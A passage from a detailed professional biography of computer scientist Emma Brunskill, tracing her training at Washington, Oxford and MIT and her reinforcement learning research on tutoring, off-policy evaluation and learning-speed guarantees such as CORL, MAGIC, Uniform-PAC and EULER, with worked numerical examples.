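# Emma Brunskill: A Professional Biography

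## Studies at Washington, Oxford and MIT, and the Berkeley postdoc (to 2011)

Emma Brunskill is an American computer scientist who studies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to good outcomes from the results of its own or others' decisions. She focuses on settings where data are scarce and mistakes have serious consequences, especially education and healthcare. She moved to Stanford in 2017, and Stanford University's profile page *Emma Brunskill* lists her as an associate professor of computer science.

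### A tutoring example

A program that teaches children to add fractions might, at each turn, either show the pupil a worked example or set a problem, ending the lesson once the pupil has grasped the rule. If a worked example teaches the rule half the time and a problem only a quarter of the time, a pupil who sees only worked examples needs two turns on average, compared with four for a pupil who gets only problems.

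This lesson is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It has states (the pupil has learned the rule or has not), actions (example or problem), rewards (here, minus one for each turn of the lesson) and probabilities of moving to the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so how the pupil got stuck doesn't matter. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation. The best policy here is to show worked examples until the pupil has learned the rule, and anyone who knows the probabilities can work that out before the first lesson.

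In reinforcement learning, the program starts without the probabilities. It has to use some pupils' time to learn about actions whose value is uncertain by trying them, which is called exploration. If it stops exploring too early, it may keep choosing problems permanently because the first two pupils happened to do well on them, but if it never stops, it never uses what it has learned. Sample efficiency is how little experience a program needs before it makes good decisions, measured here by the number of pupils.

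Researchers measure a program's losses during learning in two main ways. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. If the program gives only problems to its first 30 pupils and worked examples to everyone after them, each of the 30 loses two turns on average, and the regret is 60 turns. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits, with high probability, the number of times the learner acts worse than near-optimally. For instance, it might guarantee with 95 per cent probability that no more than 500 choices fall short of the best by more than a set margin. It does not limit how bad each of those 500 choices can be, which matters a good deal if the learner is choosing drug doses.

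### Washington, Oxford and back to MIT

Brunskill grew up in Seattle and nearby Edmonds and enrolled at the University of Washington at 15, through its Early Entrance Program. The Seattle Times' *UW praises its scholars* (2000) lists seven research teams she worked with as an undergraduate, in subjects ranging from medical genetics and geophysics to particle physics, operating systems and data mining. The local Herald counted six projects. In 1999 she was also a summer student at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva.

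Brunskill was at first more drawn to physics than to computer science. In the acknowledgements of her 2009 doctoral thesis, *Compact Parametric Models for Efficient Sequential Decision Making in High-dimensional, Uncertain Domains*, she thanks Brian Bershad, who taught her operating systems, for encouraging her to look beyond physics and seriously consider computer science. She also credits Hank Levy and Gretta Smith, the graduate student who supervised her first computing project, with persuading her that she belonged in the field.

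A course project in her last year seems to have settled the matter. With two teammates, Brunskill built a system that recognised American Sign Language. A person signed into a video camera and letters appeared on a computer screen, Reardon reported in the Herald's *Edmonds woman, 21, named Rhodes Scholar*. Brunskill worked on the hardware. "I finally understood the power of computer engineering," she said in MIT News' *Students win Rhodes, Marshall Scholarships*, explaining that the same skills would let her do interesting analytical research and make a concrete difference to people.

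She graduated magna cum laude in computer engineering and physics in June 2000 and began a doctorate that autumn at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. In December the Rhodes committees chose her as one of 32 American scholars from 950 applicants. She was the University of Washington's first Rhodes Scholar in 20 years, and according to The Seattle Times, the sign-language system caught the selectors' interest. Edward Lazowska, who chaired the computer science department, had written in his nomination letter that no student in his 23 years there had shown more promise. MIT's list of winners, *Rhodes Scholars*, includes her under 2001, the year she took up the award, and records Washington's endorsement.

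She told Reardon she planned to stay at MIT until June, spend two years at Oxford studying experimental psychology with a focus on neuroscience, and then return to MIT to finish her doctorate. The reports of the award don't explain why she chose that subject after studying physics and computing. She went to Magdalen College in 2001 and took a master's degree in neuroscience.

Sources disagree about the date of that degree. Coursalytics' *Emma Brunskill*, a course-listing page, and the curriculum vitae Brunskill kept at Carnegie Mellon both give 2002. The Org's *Emma Brunskill*, an entry on a site that collects organisation charts, has her studying for it from 2001 to 2003. The year 2002 is more likely, because the same entry has her MIT doctorate running "from 2009 to the present", so its dates deserve little trust. The longer span may reflect the two years she had planned to stay.

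After Oxford, she spent a summer working in Rwanda and then returned to MIT as a graduate student. There she kept up her interest in international development through projects with Bill Thies, Somani Patnaik and Manish Bhardwaj, which MIT's Public Service Center helped fund. In her thesis, she describes these projects as far from her doctoral research.

The library record for Brunskill's MIT thesis, dated 2009, lists her doctorate as a "Ph. D." *Emma Brunskill*, a page from Stanford's King Center on Global Development, instead credits her with "a DPhil from MIT". DPhil is Oxford's abbreviation for a doctorate of philosophy, and MIT does not use it. Her Oxford degree was a master's.

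### The 2009 thesis

Nicholas Roy, a roboticist, supervised the thesis. Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez of MIT sat on the committee with Michael Littman of Rutgers University, who Brunskill says pushed her towards theory.

Brunskill wrote algorithms for two kinds of problem, which she illustrates with the running example of a driver. A newcomer to a city, with a working GPS and good mirrors, knows where she is and where the other cars are, but has yet to learn how the local traffic behaves. This is a reinforcement learning problem. A long-time resident whose GPS and radio have broken knows how traffic behaves, but has to work out what is around her from glances in the mirror. She faces a partially observable process, in which she must infer the hidden state from noisy observations.

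The newcomer's difficulty is the number of states. A common approach divides each variable into bins and treats each combination of bins as a separate state. With ten bins per variable, three variables make 1,000 states and ten variables make ten billion. R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, estimates the effect of each action in each state separately, so experience on one stretch of road doesn't help on the next. The data it needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. Assuming that the same law of motion holds everywhere makes learning fast, but the result is wrong wherever gravel behaves differently from tarmac.

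Brunskill's algorithm sits between the two. Its name is CORL, for Continuous-state Offset-dynamics Reinforcement Learner, and it relies on sorting states into a few types, such as carpet and rocks, or highway and side street. Within a type, each action has the same effect:

*next state = current state + average shift + random noise*

The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose shift and spread depend only on the type and the action. The phrase "compact parametric model" in the thesis title refers to this use of a formula with a few adjustable numbers instead of an enormous table. With ten variables, each pair of type and action needs 10 numbers for the shift and 55 for the spread, and every visit to any state of that type helps to estimate them.

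CORL starts by treating every pair of type and action as unknown and assigns each unknown pair the highest value that any course of action could earn. It then computes the best policy under this assumption and follows it, which leads it towards whatever it has not yet tried. Once it has tried a pair a set number of times, it replaces the assumption with estimates from the data and computes the policy again. This optimism comes from R-max. The types and the formula reduce the amount of data needed.

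Brunskill proved a PAC bound for CORL. For any chosen margin ε and failure probability δ, CORL follows a policy within 4ε of the best on all but a limited number of time steps, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. That number grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the numbers of variables, types and actions. To estimate shift and spread to a given accuracy, each type-action pair needs a number of trials that grows with the square of the number of variables. Accurate estimates put the estimated bell curve close to the true one, and Brunskill showed that close curves give nearly the same value for any policy. Because the number of pairs is finite and each needs a limited number of trials, the number of exploratory steps is limited. Her proof also accounts for the error from solving the decision problem only approximately, since no general exact method existed for continuous states.

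The theorem covers how much data CORL needs but not how long it takes to compute. CORL still finds its policy by laying a grid over the states, and Brunskill acknowledged that in the worst case this work grows exponentially with the number of variables. None of her four tests of CORL had more than four variables. Someone must also supply the types and the rewards in advance.

The test results were encouraging but modest. On Puddle World, a standard benchmark in which an agent crosses a square while avoiding two puddles, CORL averaged a reward of −19.9 over its first 50 attempts, compared with about −130 for a rival method, Fitted R-max. But CORL had a head start because it was given the rewards and the information that actions work the same way across the whole square. By the second 50 attempts, Fitted R-max had caught up.

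A simulated trip to the airport is more instructive because the best route depends on how much speeds vary as well as on their average. The highway was faster on average but less predictable than the side streets. With 60 minutes left, CORL learned to risk the highway because the side streets were always too slow. With 70 minutes it took the side streets, which were just fast enough, and with 90 it went back to the highway. Average speeds alone would have given no basis for choosing the side streets at 70 minutes.

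To simulate a drive to work, Brunskill drew the car's movements from GPS records of real cars around Boston. Real speeds do not follow a bell curve, partly because the cars never went backwards, so this was a fair test of CORL when its bell-curve assumption is wrong. CORL still reached the office consistently. With three types of road, it averaged a reward of 0.27 on attempts 10 to 50, compared with 0.00 when it treated all roads alike. Q-learning, a standard method that does not model how the car moves, averaged −3.25 and needed about 500 attempts before it began to arrive reliably.

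In the last test, a LEGO robot tracked by an overhead camera had to cross carpet and rocks to reach a goal. CORL's competitor in this test, which Littman, his student Bethany Leffler and Timothy Edmunds had developed in 2007, also used types. Both algorithms came close to the best possible reward, over only three runs each. CORL's advantage was that its computing time stayed roughly constant from one attempt to the next, while the other algorithm's kept growing.

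This part of the thesis was joint work with Leffler, Lihong Li and Littman, all then at Rutgers, and Roy. They presented the algorithm in a conference paper, *CORL* (Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues, 2008), and published the journal version, *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models* (Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues, 2009), the summer Brunskill submitted her thesis.

For the resident with the broken GPS, Brunskill assumed that the program is given a model of how the world works and asked how it should plan when it can observe only part of that world. Such a planner keeps a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it after every action and observation. Her main planner for this problem looks a few steps ahead from the current belief, which it describes with simple shapes instead of a long list of states. In one simulation, a car had to reach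 an exit among seven other cars while looking in only one direction at a time. A plain grid would have had more than 10²¹ states. The planner instead used a rectangle to represent where each of the other cars might be.

On a short version of the problem, Brunskill's planner earned twice the reward of the best grid-based planner in about half the time. In a version with an awkward starting position and a penalty of 1,000 for crashing, it averaged 0, while a planner that treated its best guess as certain averaged −822. On the longest route, the simulated car reached its exit without checking its blind spot because another car was unlikely to be there, and she nicknamed the planner a "Boston driver". She could guarantee near-optimal decisions when the program revised its beliefs exactly, but she wrote that she had no such guarantee for the rectangles, which are an approximation.

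### Berkeley and the turn to teaching

After MIT, Brunskill went to the University of California, Berkeley, where she stayed until 2011. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Emma Brunskill*, lists a Mathematical Sciences Postdoctoral Fellowship from the National Science Foundation as her funding there. At Berkeley she began to work on teaching, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, separately, with Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths, who studied human learning with computational models. Her thesis shows little sign of this interest. Its introduction mentions robots, investment and several medical uses, including treating epilepsy and dosing drugs for anaemia, but not schools.

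The two are mathematically close. The fractions lesson earlier in this section assumed, unrealistically, that the program can see whether the pupil knows the rule. A real tutor sees only the pupil's answers, and a pupil who knows the rule sometimes slips, while one who doesn't sometimes guesses right. Teaching is therefore a partially observable process, in which the pupil's knowledge is the hidden state and the answers are noisy observations.

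Suppose a pupil starts without the rule and sees two worked examples, each with a 50 per cent chance of teaching it. The program's belief that the pupil now has the rule is 75 per cent. It then asks a short test question, which pupils who have the rule answer correctly nine times in ten and other pupils two times in ten. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, puts the belief at 93 per cent after a right answer and 27 per cent after a wrong one. A policy for this tutor assigns an action to each level of belief. It might move on to the next topic above 90 per cent and show another example below that.

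The question taught the pupil nothing, so it would have been a wasted turn in the first version of the lesson. Here it is useful because the answer changes what the program should do next. A practice problem teaches less than a worked example, but it also produces an answer, so a good policy may well mix the two. Simple rules of thumb for tutoring have no obvious way to weigh teaching the pupil against finding out what the pupil knows. Planning over beliefs does this automatically by comparing the total reward that each choice leads to.

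The obstacles are the same as in the thesis. Twenty skills that a pupil either has or lacks make more than a million possible states of knowledge. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation, because with three possible actions and two possible answers to each, a plan of five steps has 7,776 branches and a plan of ten has about 60 million.

Brunskill had specified how the other cars moved in the driving simulation, but for teaching, researchers have to use the records of earlier pupils to estimate how likely a worked example is to help a particular child understand, and how often children slip or guess. If those estimates are poor, a plan that looks excellent on the computer may teach badly. Brunskill ran into this problem repeatedly in her tutoring experiments after she became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in 2011.

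## Carnegie Mellon, 2011 to 2017: tutoring software and learning from past data

Brunskill joined Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, in Pittsburgh, in August 2011. The following spring, Microsoft Research chose her as one of seven Faculty Fellows for 2012. The fellowship recognises promising young computer science academics. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2012), it gives them cash, Microsoft software and invitations to conferences, and doesn't require them to promise a particular result. Brunskill planned to spend the money on students and postdocs, and one of her aims was "self-improving educational software that teaches better as it interacts with more students".

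Brunskill developed part of this plan into theory. Suppose pupils fall into a few types that nobody has described beforehand. A program that has taught enough pupils can identify the types. It then only has to find out which type a new pupil belongs to, which takes much less data than starting from scratch. Brunskill describes her PAC and regret bounds for such a series of related tasks as the first proof that experience on earlier tasks can speed up learning on later ones.

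Brunskill then received two more early-career awards. One was a National Science Foundation CAREER award, which Stanford University's *Selected Awards and Honors* dates to 2014. CAREER awards are the foundation's most prestigious grants for early-career faculty, and they fund teaching and outreach as well as research. Brown University's five winners in 2016 each received about $500,000 over five years, according to *Five Brown faculty win NSF CAREER awards* (2016).

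In 2015 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research named Brunskill one of its Young Investigators. According to the office's *Department of the Navy Announces 2015 Young Investigators* (2015), it chose 36 people from 383 proposals, all of them within five years of starting a tenure-track post. They shared $18.8 million over three years, an average of about $520,000 each, for costs such as equipment and graduate students' stipends. The office's *2015 Young Investigator Award Recipients* lists her proposal as "Better Reinforcement Learning with Online Representation Discovery and Sample Efficient Learning". "Representation discovery" means that the program learns how best to describe the situations it encounters.

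### The Fractions Tutor grant

A much larger grant, of $1,497,264, came from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The grant ran from September 2013 to August 2017, with Brunskill as principal investigator and Vincent Aleven as co-principal investigator. They set out to extend the Fractions Tutor, a web-based program for fourth and fifth graders that mainly helped pupils work out rules from practice and refine them. They planned to add activities for understanding why the rules hold and for building fluency, and software to choose each child's next activity.

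The Institute of Education Sciences' *Use of Machine Learning to Adaptively Select Activity Types* (2013) describes the plan. The team would use records from about 700 pupils to design the selection method. They would then randomly assign between 75 and 270 pupils to the existing tutor, a version with more types of activity, or a version that also adapted their order to the pupil. In a final experiment, about 800 pupils would use the tutor in five waves, and the software would use the data from each wave to improve its choices. That experiment would have no control group, so a later wave might do better just because its classes were stronger.

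The institute lists three publications from the grant. From their titles, none appears to report the results of either experiment. One presents a method for evaluating sequences of activities from existing data, and another is the 2019 *Science* paper on safety constraints that Brunskill wrote with Philip Thomas.

### Judging a policy from old records

A classroom trial takes months, and a bad policy wastes the children's time. Much of Brunskill's work at Carnegie Mellon was therefore on off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well a new one would do.

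Researchers can build a model of pupils from the records and try the new policy on it. But a model that predicts pupils better doesn't necessarily lead to better teaching, because it can score well by predicting details that have no bearing on what to teach next. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) compared models of players of a fractions game. Those with 15 or 20 hidden states predicted new players' behaviour better than one with ten but produced weaker policies.

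Importance sampling needs no model of the pupil. It gives more weight to past lessons that the new policy would have been more likely than the old policy to produce, and less to the others. For each decision in a lesson, the method divides the probability that the new policy would have made it by the probability that the old policy would. The lesson's weight is the product of these ratios.

Suppose the old tutor tossed a coin at every turn to choose between a worked example and a problem, while the new policy would choose the worked example nine times in ten. Each worked example in the records then has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each problem has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Four lessons of two turns, each ending in a test marked out of ten, might look like this:

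| First turn | Second turn | Weight | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Example | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 | 8 |
| Example | Problem | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 6 |
| Problem | Example | 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 | 5 |
| Problem | Problem | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 4 |

The old tutor's pupils averaged 5.75. Multiplying each score by its weight, adding the results and dividing by four gives an estimate of 7.51 for the new policy. This works only if someone knows the old tutor's probabilities, and if the old tutor had some chance of doing anything the new one might do.

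The estimate is unbiased, which means that if the data were collected many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Any single estimate can still be far off. If the coin had produced two lessons with only worked examples and none with only problems, with the same scores as in the table, the estimate would be 13.95 on a test marked out of ten. With those two counts reversed, it would be 1.07.

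More decisions make this worse because the ratios multiply. A ten-turn lesson with only worked examples has a weight of about 357, but only one in 1,024 ten-turn lessons follows that pattern. The variance of the weights is 1.69 for two turns, about 140 for ten and nearly 20,000 for twenty. A variant called weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of lessons. It helps a good deal, changing the two bad estimates above to 7.75 and 5.35, but it introduces a small bias.

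### Refraction

The fractions game, Refraction, was a puzzle from the University of Washington's Center for Game Science. Players split laser beams to send spaceships the right amount of power. More than 500,000 people had played it, but many who found it online soon gave up. Travis Mandel, Yun-En Liu and Zoran Popović of the Center worked with Brunskill and Sergey Levine of Stanford to find an order of topics that would keep players from leaving.

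The early part of the game has seven concepts, each taught in two to four levels. A policy chooses six of them, one at a time. Because some concepts must come before others, there are 560 possible fixed orders, plus any number of policies that adapt to the player. Six decisions are few enough for importance sampling to be useful.

For about six weeks, a version of the game on the educational website BrainPOP chose at random among the permitted concepts, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. The team took 4,500 measurements of play at each choice and compressed them into two. They used these to train a model with ten hidden states, then used the model to plan an adaptive policy. Because the mix of players changes over time, for instance during school holidays, they divided the data into five successive periods and tested each policy on a period they had left out of its training.

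Brunskill puts the predicted gain in engagement from the best policy at 30 per cent. The team then tested it and three other policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each policy. The adaptive policy scored 32 per cent higher on average than both a random order and the order the game's designers had chosen. The designers had playtested their order thoroughly, but it did no better than the random one. All four results fell within the ranges estimated from the old data, although these were fairly wide.

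The gain was 0.38 concepts per player, or roughly one level. The adaptive policy was significantly better than a random order (p = 0.002), but the best fixed order was not (p = 0.112). Mandel and colleagues did not report comparing the adaptive policy directly with the best fixed order, so their test supports the policy they found more strongly than the general idea of adapting to each player.

The team measured engagement as the number of concepts a player completed after the first, counting the last only if the player also passed a final test level. This does not measure how much players learned about fractions. An exit test was impractical because players could leave the game at any time. The team argued that players must be engaged in a game to learn from it and that completing a concept takes some mastery, but acknowledged that players can eventually get through most levels by trial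 and error.

The adaptive policy seems to have moved players who did well in the introduction on to halves and given the others a spatial reasoning concept with no mathematics. That may be sensible teaching, but it could also raise the count by putting off the mathematics. More recent work on a larger scale also suggests that keeping students going can conflict with helping them learn. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used past data to evaluate 43,000 hints and other kinds of help in an online tutor. They found trade-offs between policies that aim for correct answers and policies that aim for finished sessions.

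The Refraction policy stayed the same throughout the live test. A tutor that keeps learning is harder to evaluate from old records because its own choices would have changed the data it learned from. In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues developed three ways to give such a program only the kind of data it would have met running live, and tested them on records that included data from an educational game. Brunskill and Popović jointly supervised Mandel's doctoral thesis, *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In 2015, Brunskill, Popović and Min Li won a National Science Foundation grant for machine learning in education.

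### Doubly robust estimators and MAGIC

For longer sequences of decisions, Brunskill and Thomas, then a postdoc in her group, brought models back in. A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's forecast and uses the records to correct it:

*estimate = forecast for the new policy + average of [weight × (actual score − forecast score)]*

Suppose a model forecasts scores of 7, 6, 6 and 4 for the four kinds of lesson in the table. Its forecast for the new policy is then 6.79. The pupil in the top row did one point better than forecast, and the pupil in the third row did one point worse. The weighted corrections average 0.72, which brings the estimate to 7.51, the same as before. The model helps when the records are unrepresentative. The two sets of lessons that gave estimates of 13.95 and 1.07 now give 8.32 and 6.70, because the large weights multiply only the model's errors, not whole scores.

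The method is called "doubly robust" because the estimate can be good if either the old tutor's probabilities or the model is accurate. If the probabilities are right, the corrections remove the model's bias on average, even when the model is poor. Mistakes in the probabilities do little harm if the model is accurate.

Statisticians had used such estimators for years, and in 2015 Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended them to sequences of decisions, with a correction at every step. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the requirement that the sequences have a known maximum length. They also divided by the sum of the weights, as in weighted importance sampling. This introduces some bias, but mean squared error is variance plus the square of bias, so a little bias is worth accepting if the variance drops enough. This was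 a shift for Brunskill. In the Refraction paper two years earlier, she and her co-authors had rejected weighted importance sampling because they found its bias unattractive when the stakes are high.

In Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, the weighted doubly robust estimator beat every other estimator based on importance sampling. But when the model was accurate, using it alone could give an error about ten times smaller. They therefore designed MAGIC (for "model and guided importance sampling combining") to set how much weight each method gets.

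MAGIC computes several estimates, each using the weighted records for the first few decisions and the model for the rest. They range from an estimate based only on the model to the weighted doubly robust estimate. MAGIC then averages them in the proportions it calculates will give the lowest mean squared error.

To do this, MAGIC needs the variance and bias of each estimate. The variance can be estimated from the records, but the bias depends on the true value, which is unknown. Thomas and Brunskill approximated the bias by the distance from each estimate to a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. With few records, the interval is wide and most estimates fall inside it, so MAGIC gives more weight to those with low variance. As records accumulate, the interval narrows and a wrong model loses its influence.

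MAGIC usually did about as well as the better of the two methods it combines, or beat both, and its errors were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier estimators. It did best on a problem where some information is hidden only at the start, as when a tutor doesn't yet know what a new pupil knows, because it could use the records for the early decisions and the model for the later ones. All the tests were small simulations, most of which Thomas and Brunskill had built to show the strengths and weaknesses of particular methods, so gains this large may not carry over to real pupils. According to Brunskill, MAGIC was still the best performer in some settings of a 2020 comparison.

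### Unbiased estimates and unfair choices

People usually evaluate policies to choose between them. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill showed that choosing with unbiased estimates can select the worse policy more than half the time. They called a selection method fair if it is at least as likely to pick the best policy as any other policy. Fairness in this sense does not refer to fairness between groups of people.

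In their simplest example, one action always earns 0.1 and another always earns 1. The old policy takes the poor action nine times in ten, and the new policy always takes the good one. A single record from the old policy has a 90 per cent chance of showing the poor action. The estimate for the new policy is then 0, because it would never have taken that action, so the old policy looks better, at 0.1. The other 10 per cent of the time, the estimate for the new policy is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. These estimates average 1, the correct value, but the comparison favours the worse policy nine times in ten. More records help, but however many there are, the problem returns if the old policy takes the good action rarely enough.

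The same thing happens in less artificial cases. In one simulation, a short-sighted policy collected small immediate rewards, while a much better policy earned a large reward later. With 1,000 records, Doroudi and colleagues found that importance sampling favoured the short-sighted policy about 60 per cent of the time, and weighted importance sampling favoured it about 95 per cent of the time, despite having lower variance.

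Importance sampling can also favour policies that do well in short episodes, because a long episode's weight is the product of more ratios and is usually tiny. In another simulation, the better policy was worth about 39.5 and the worse one 1.4, but their median estimates were 0.01 and 0.98. This matters for educational games, where levels that are too hard make pupils quit early, leaving short records. Refraction's players could also quit early, which is a good reason to trust the live test more than the prediction.

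Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill proved that the choice is fair if there are enough records for the size of the weights and the gap between the policies. In the coin-tossing tutor example, one policy might pick worked examples nine times in ten and another might pick problems just as often. To detect a difference of one point on the test between them, the formula requires about 1,500 lessons of two turns, or nearly 18 million lessons of ten. When the condition isn't met, their algorithm does not choose a policy.

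They also suggested a practical remedy for records of different lengths, which is to make a separate estimate for each length and then combine the estimates. This worked in simulations but has no guarantee, and they thought it needed more development for cases in which the policy itself affects how long people stay. They noted that estimators combining models with importance sampling are also unfair, so MAGIC does not solve the problem. The Institute of Education Sciences grant and the CAREER award helped pay for this research. The paper won the best paper award at the 2017 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which accepted 87 of 282 papers.

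### AlphaGo and the case for careful exploration

In January 2016 Brunskill was an invited panellist at New York University's Future of AI Symposium, according to Stanford University's *News*. That March, after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, she wrote about it for The New York Times. Guess quotes two passages from her piece in *How Far Can AlphaGo’s Artificial Intelligence Go?*. Brunskill called the program's success impressive and expected its methods to benefit fields such as robotics. But AlphaGo had improved by playing simulated games, where losing harms no one, while the mistakes of a trainee teacher or a medical intern affect real pupils and patients. Good simulators of human behaviour are also very hard to build. She saw "a huge need for methods that can carefully explore new strategies with real people".

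She had made a similar case at the 2015 symposium on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making, where she also received a best paper award. In the abstract of her talk, posted on VideoLectures, she wrote that a program should learn from as little experience as possible because each decision affects a real person. Off-policy evaluation can rule out some bad policies before anyone tries them, but it is little help in judging actions that the old policy never took. Learning about those actions requires exploration. Brunskill studied the theory of exploration with Christoph Dann at Carnegie Mellon and then at Stanford, which she joined in spring 2017.

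## Stanford from 2017 to 2023: limits of learning speed, safety constraints and tenure

Brunskill joined Stanford as an assistant professor. Her published biographies don't explain why she left Carnegie Mellon. She was still an assistant professor in November 2019, when Stanford News (2019) reported on her work on safety constraints. She was a tenured associate professor by April 2022, when Rhodes House in Oxford published an interview with her, *Alumni Q&A* (Brunskill, 2022). The biographies don't give the year of her promotion.

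### Uniform-PAC

At Stanford, Brunskill continued to study how quickly any program can learn by trial and error. Many algorithms in this field, like CORL, assign high value to options they have hardly tried. On Russ Altman's radio programme *The Future of Everything*, Brunskill compared this to ordering a disappointing dish again in case the chef had been having a bad day. She and her group proved that in some settings no strategy learns faster than this one.

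To prove such things, researchers have to decide what counts as learning well, and both of the usual measures have gaps. Take each patient's treatment as one episode, and call the shortfall from the best policy the patient's loss. Regret is the total loss over all patients. Suppose an algorithm's regret after *T* patients is guaranteed to be at most √*T*. After 10,000 patients, the regret can be as high as 100. Every patient could have lost 0.01, or 100 patients could have lost a full point each and the rest nothing. The limit also keeps growing, to 1,000 after a million patients. An algorithm with the best possible regret bound can therefore give the worst treatment to an unlimited number of patients, as long as these cases become rarer.

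A PAC bound does not limit losses smaller than its margin. Many algorithms designed to satisfy such a bound stop learning once their losses are within the margin. If the margin is 0.1, for example, every later patient may do 0.05 worse than under the best policy.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proposed a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, which covers every margin ε at once:

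*with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε above 0: number of episodes with a loss above ε ≤ F(1/ε)*

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and *F* is a polynomial that also depends on δ and on the numbers of states, actions and steps in an episode. If *F* were 100/ε², at most 100 patients could lose more than 1 point, at most 400 more than 0.5, and at most 10,000 more than 0.1. The limit is lowest for the largest mistakes, and the algorithm has to keep improving until it reaches the best policy. A guarantee of this form also implies a regret bound that grows with √*T*, whereas an ordinary PAC bound implies at best one that grows with *T* to the power of two-thirds. For a million patients, ignoring constants, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000.

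Dann and his colleagues knew of no existing algorithm that met the new standard. Optimistic algorithms put a confidence interval around each estimate and act as if the true value were at the favourable end. Some used intervals that hold for only a limited number of episodes. Others widened their intervals with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so they had to keep trying every action in every state forever. Dann and his colleagues designed UBEV, whose intervals widen only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of trials. For a million trials, that is about 2.6, compared with 13.8 for the plain logarithm. UBEV can use new data indefinitely and still stop trying bad actions.

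Despite its guarantee, a Uniform-PAC algorithm may, with probability up to δ, settle on a poor policy and never recover. Any algorithm with a finite PAC bound must eventually abandon an action that looks slightly worse, and there is a small chance that the action was really the best one. Dann and his co-authors proved that no such algorithm can keep its regret, averaged over all runs, growing more slowly than the number of episodes in every problem.

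The formula also gives very large numbers. One simulated problem used to test UBEV had 50 states, three actions and ten steps per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula allows 75 million episodes that fall more than one point short of a possible ten for a problem of that size. No hospital has that many patients. But the formula has to cover the hardest problem of that size, and most are easier.

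### EULER

Andrea Zanette, then a doctoral student at Stanford, worked with Brunskill on guarantees that improve when the problem is easy. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm called EULER, for Episodic Upper Lower Exploration in Reinforcement learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most:

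*√(Q × S × A × T) + √S × S × A × H² × (√S + √H)*

*S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps in an episode. *T* is the total number of steps over all episodes, so *T* = *K* × *H* for *K* episodes. Each reward is between 0 and 1.

*Q* measures how much luck matters from one step to the next. For each state, action and step, Zanette and Brunskill added the variance of the immediate reward to the variance of the next state's value, meaning the reward the best policy would earn from there. *Q* is the largest of these sums. A learner can judge an action after a few trials if the states it can lead to are all about equally good, but needs many more if one of them is much worse than the others.

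The best worst-case bound has *H* in place of *Q* in the first term. EULER matches it on the hardest problems. The difference shows on a standard test called a chain, in which the states form a row and the learner earns the main reward by heading right all the way. Simple exploration strategies can take exponentially long to find it. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, *Q* is about 0.1, and the terms of the two bounds are:

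| Episodes | First term, worst case | First term, EULER on the chain | Second term, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 44,721 | 4,472 | 40,000 |
| 100 million | 447,214 | 44,721 | 40,000 |

The first term is ten times smaller for EULER, but the second doesn't shrink, so the whole bound is about half the worst-case bound after a million episodes and nearly six times smaller after 100 million. At 10,000 episodes the bound is useless because it exceeds 40,000, while the learner could lose at most 10,000. The result helps explain why some problems are easier than others, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen in a school or clinic.

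Earlier algorithms could exploit an easy problem only if they were given information about it in advance. One of them, REGAL, needed an upper limit on how much the value varies between states. Setting the limit too high increased the regret, and setting it too low made the algorithm fail. EULER receives no information about *Q*. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each state's value, and it favours little-tried actions by adding a bonus to their estimated value. The size of the bonus depends on the variance in the data so far, plus a correction for the gap between the two estimates. As data accumulate, the gap closes and the bonus approaches the size it would have if it were calculated from the true variance. The proof works because *Q* is a fixed property of the problem, even though its value is unknown.

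When actions have fully predictable results, *Q* is zero and the √*T* term disappears. Zanette and Brunskill also partly answered an open question about long tasks by showing that if the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 1, the first term of EULER's bound does not depend on the number of steps in the episode.

These guarantees apply when the program can list every state in a table. Brunskill wrote in a later research summary that her group's work had settled how fast any learner can learn in such problems, a question that had been open for 20 years. Most real problems have too many states to list, and she acknowledged that strong worst-case results were still missing for them, even when a simple formula is used to estimate a state's value.

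### Constraints on harm

Regret and PAC bounds both measure mistakes in terms of a single reward, but a doctor may care about one kind of mistake far more than the rest. A policy that is good on average can also work badly for some people. Brunskill had found that tutoring software may give some pupils too little support when its models are fitted to the whole population of pupils. She called for "transparent, accountable" methods in high-stakes fields in the abstract of a March 2019 talk, *Better Reinforcement Learning for Human in the Loop Systems* (Brunskill, 2019).

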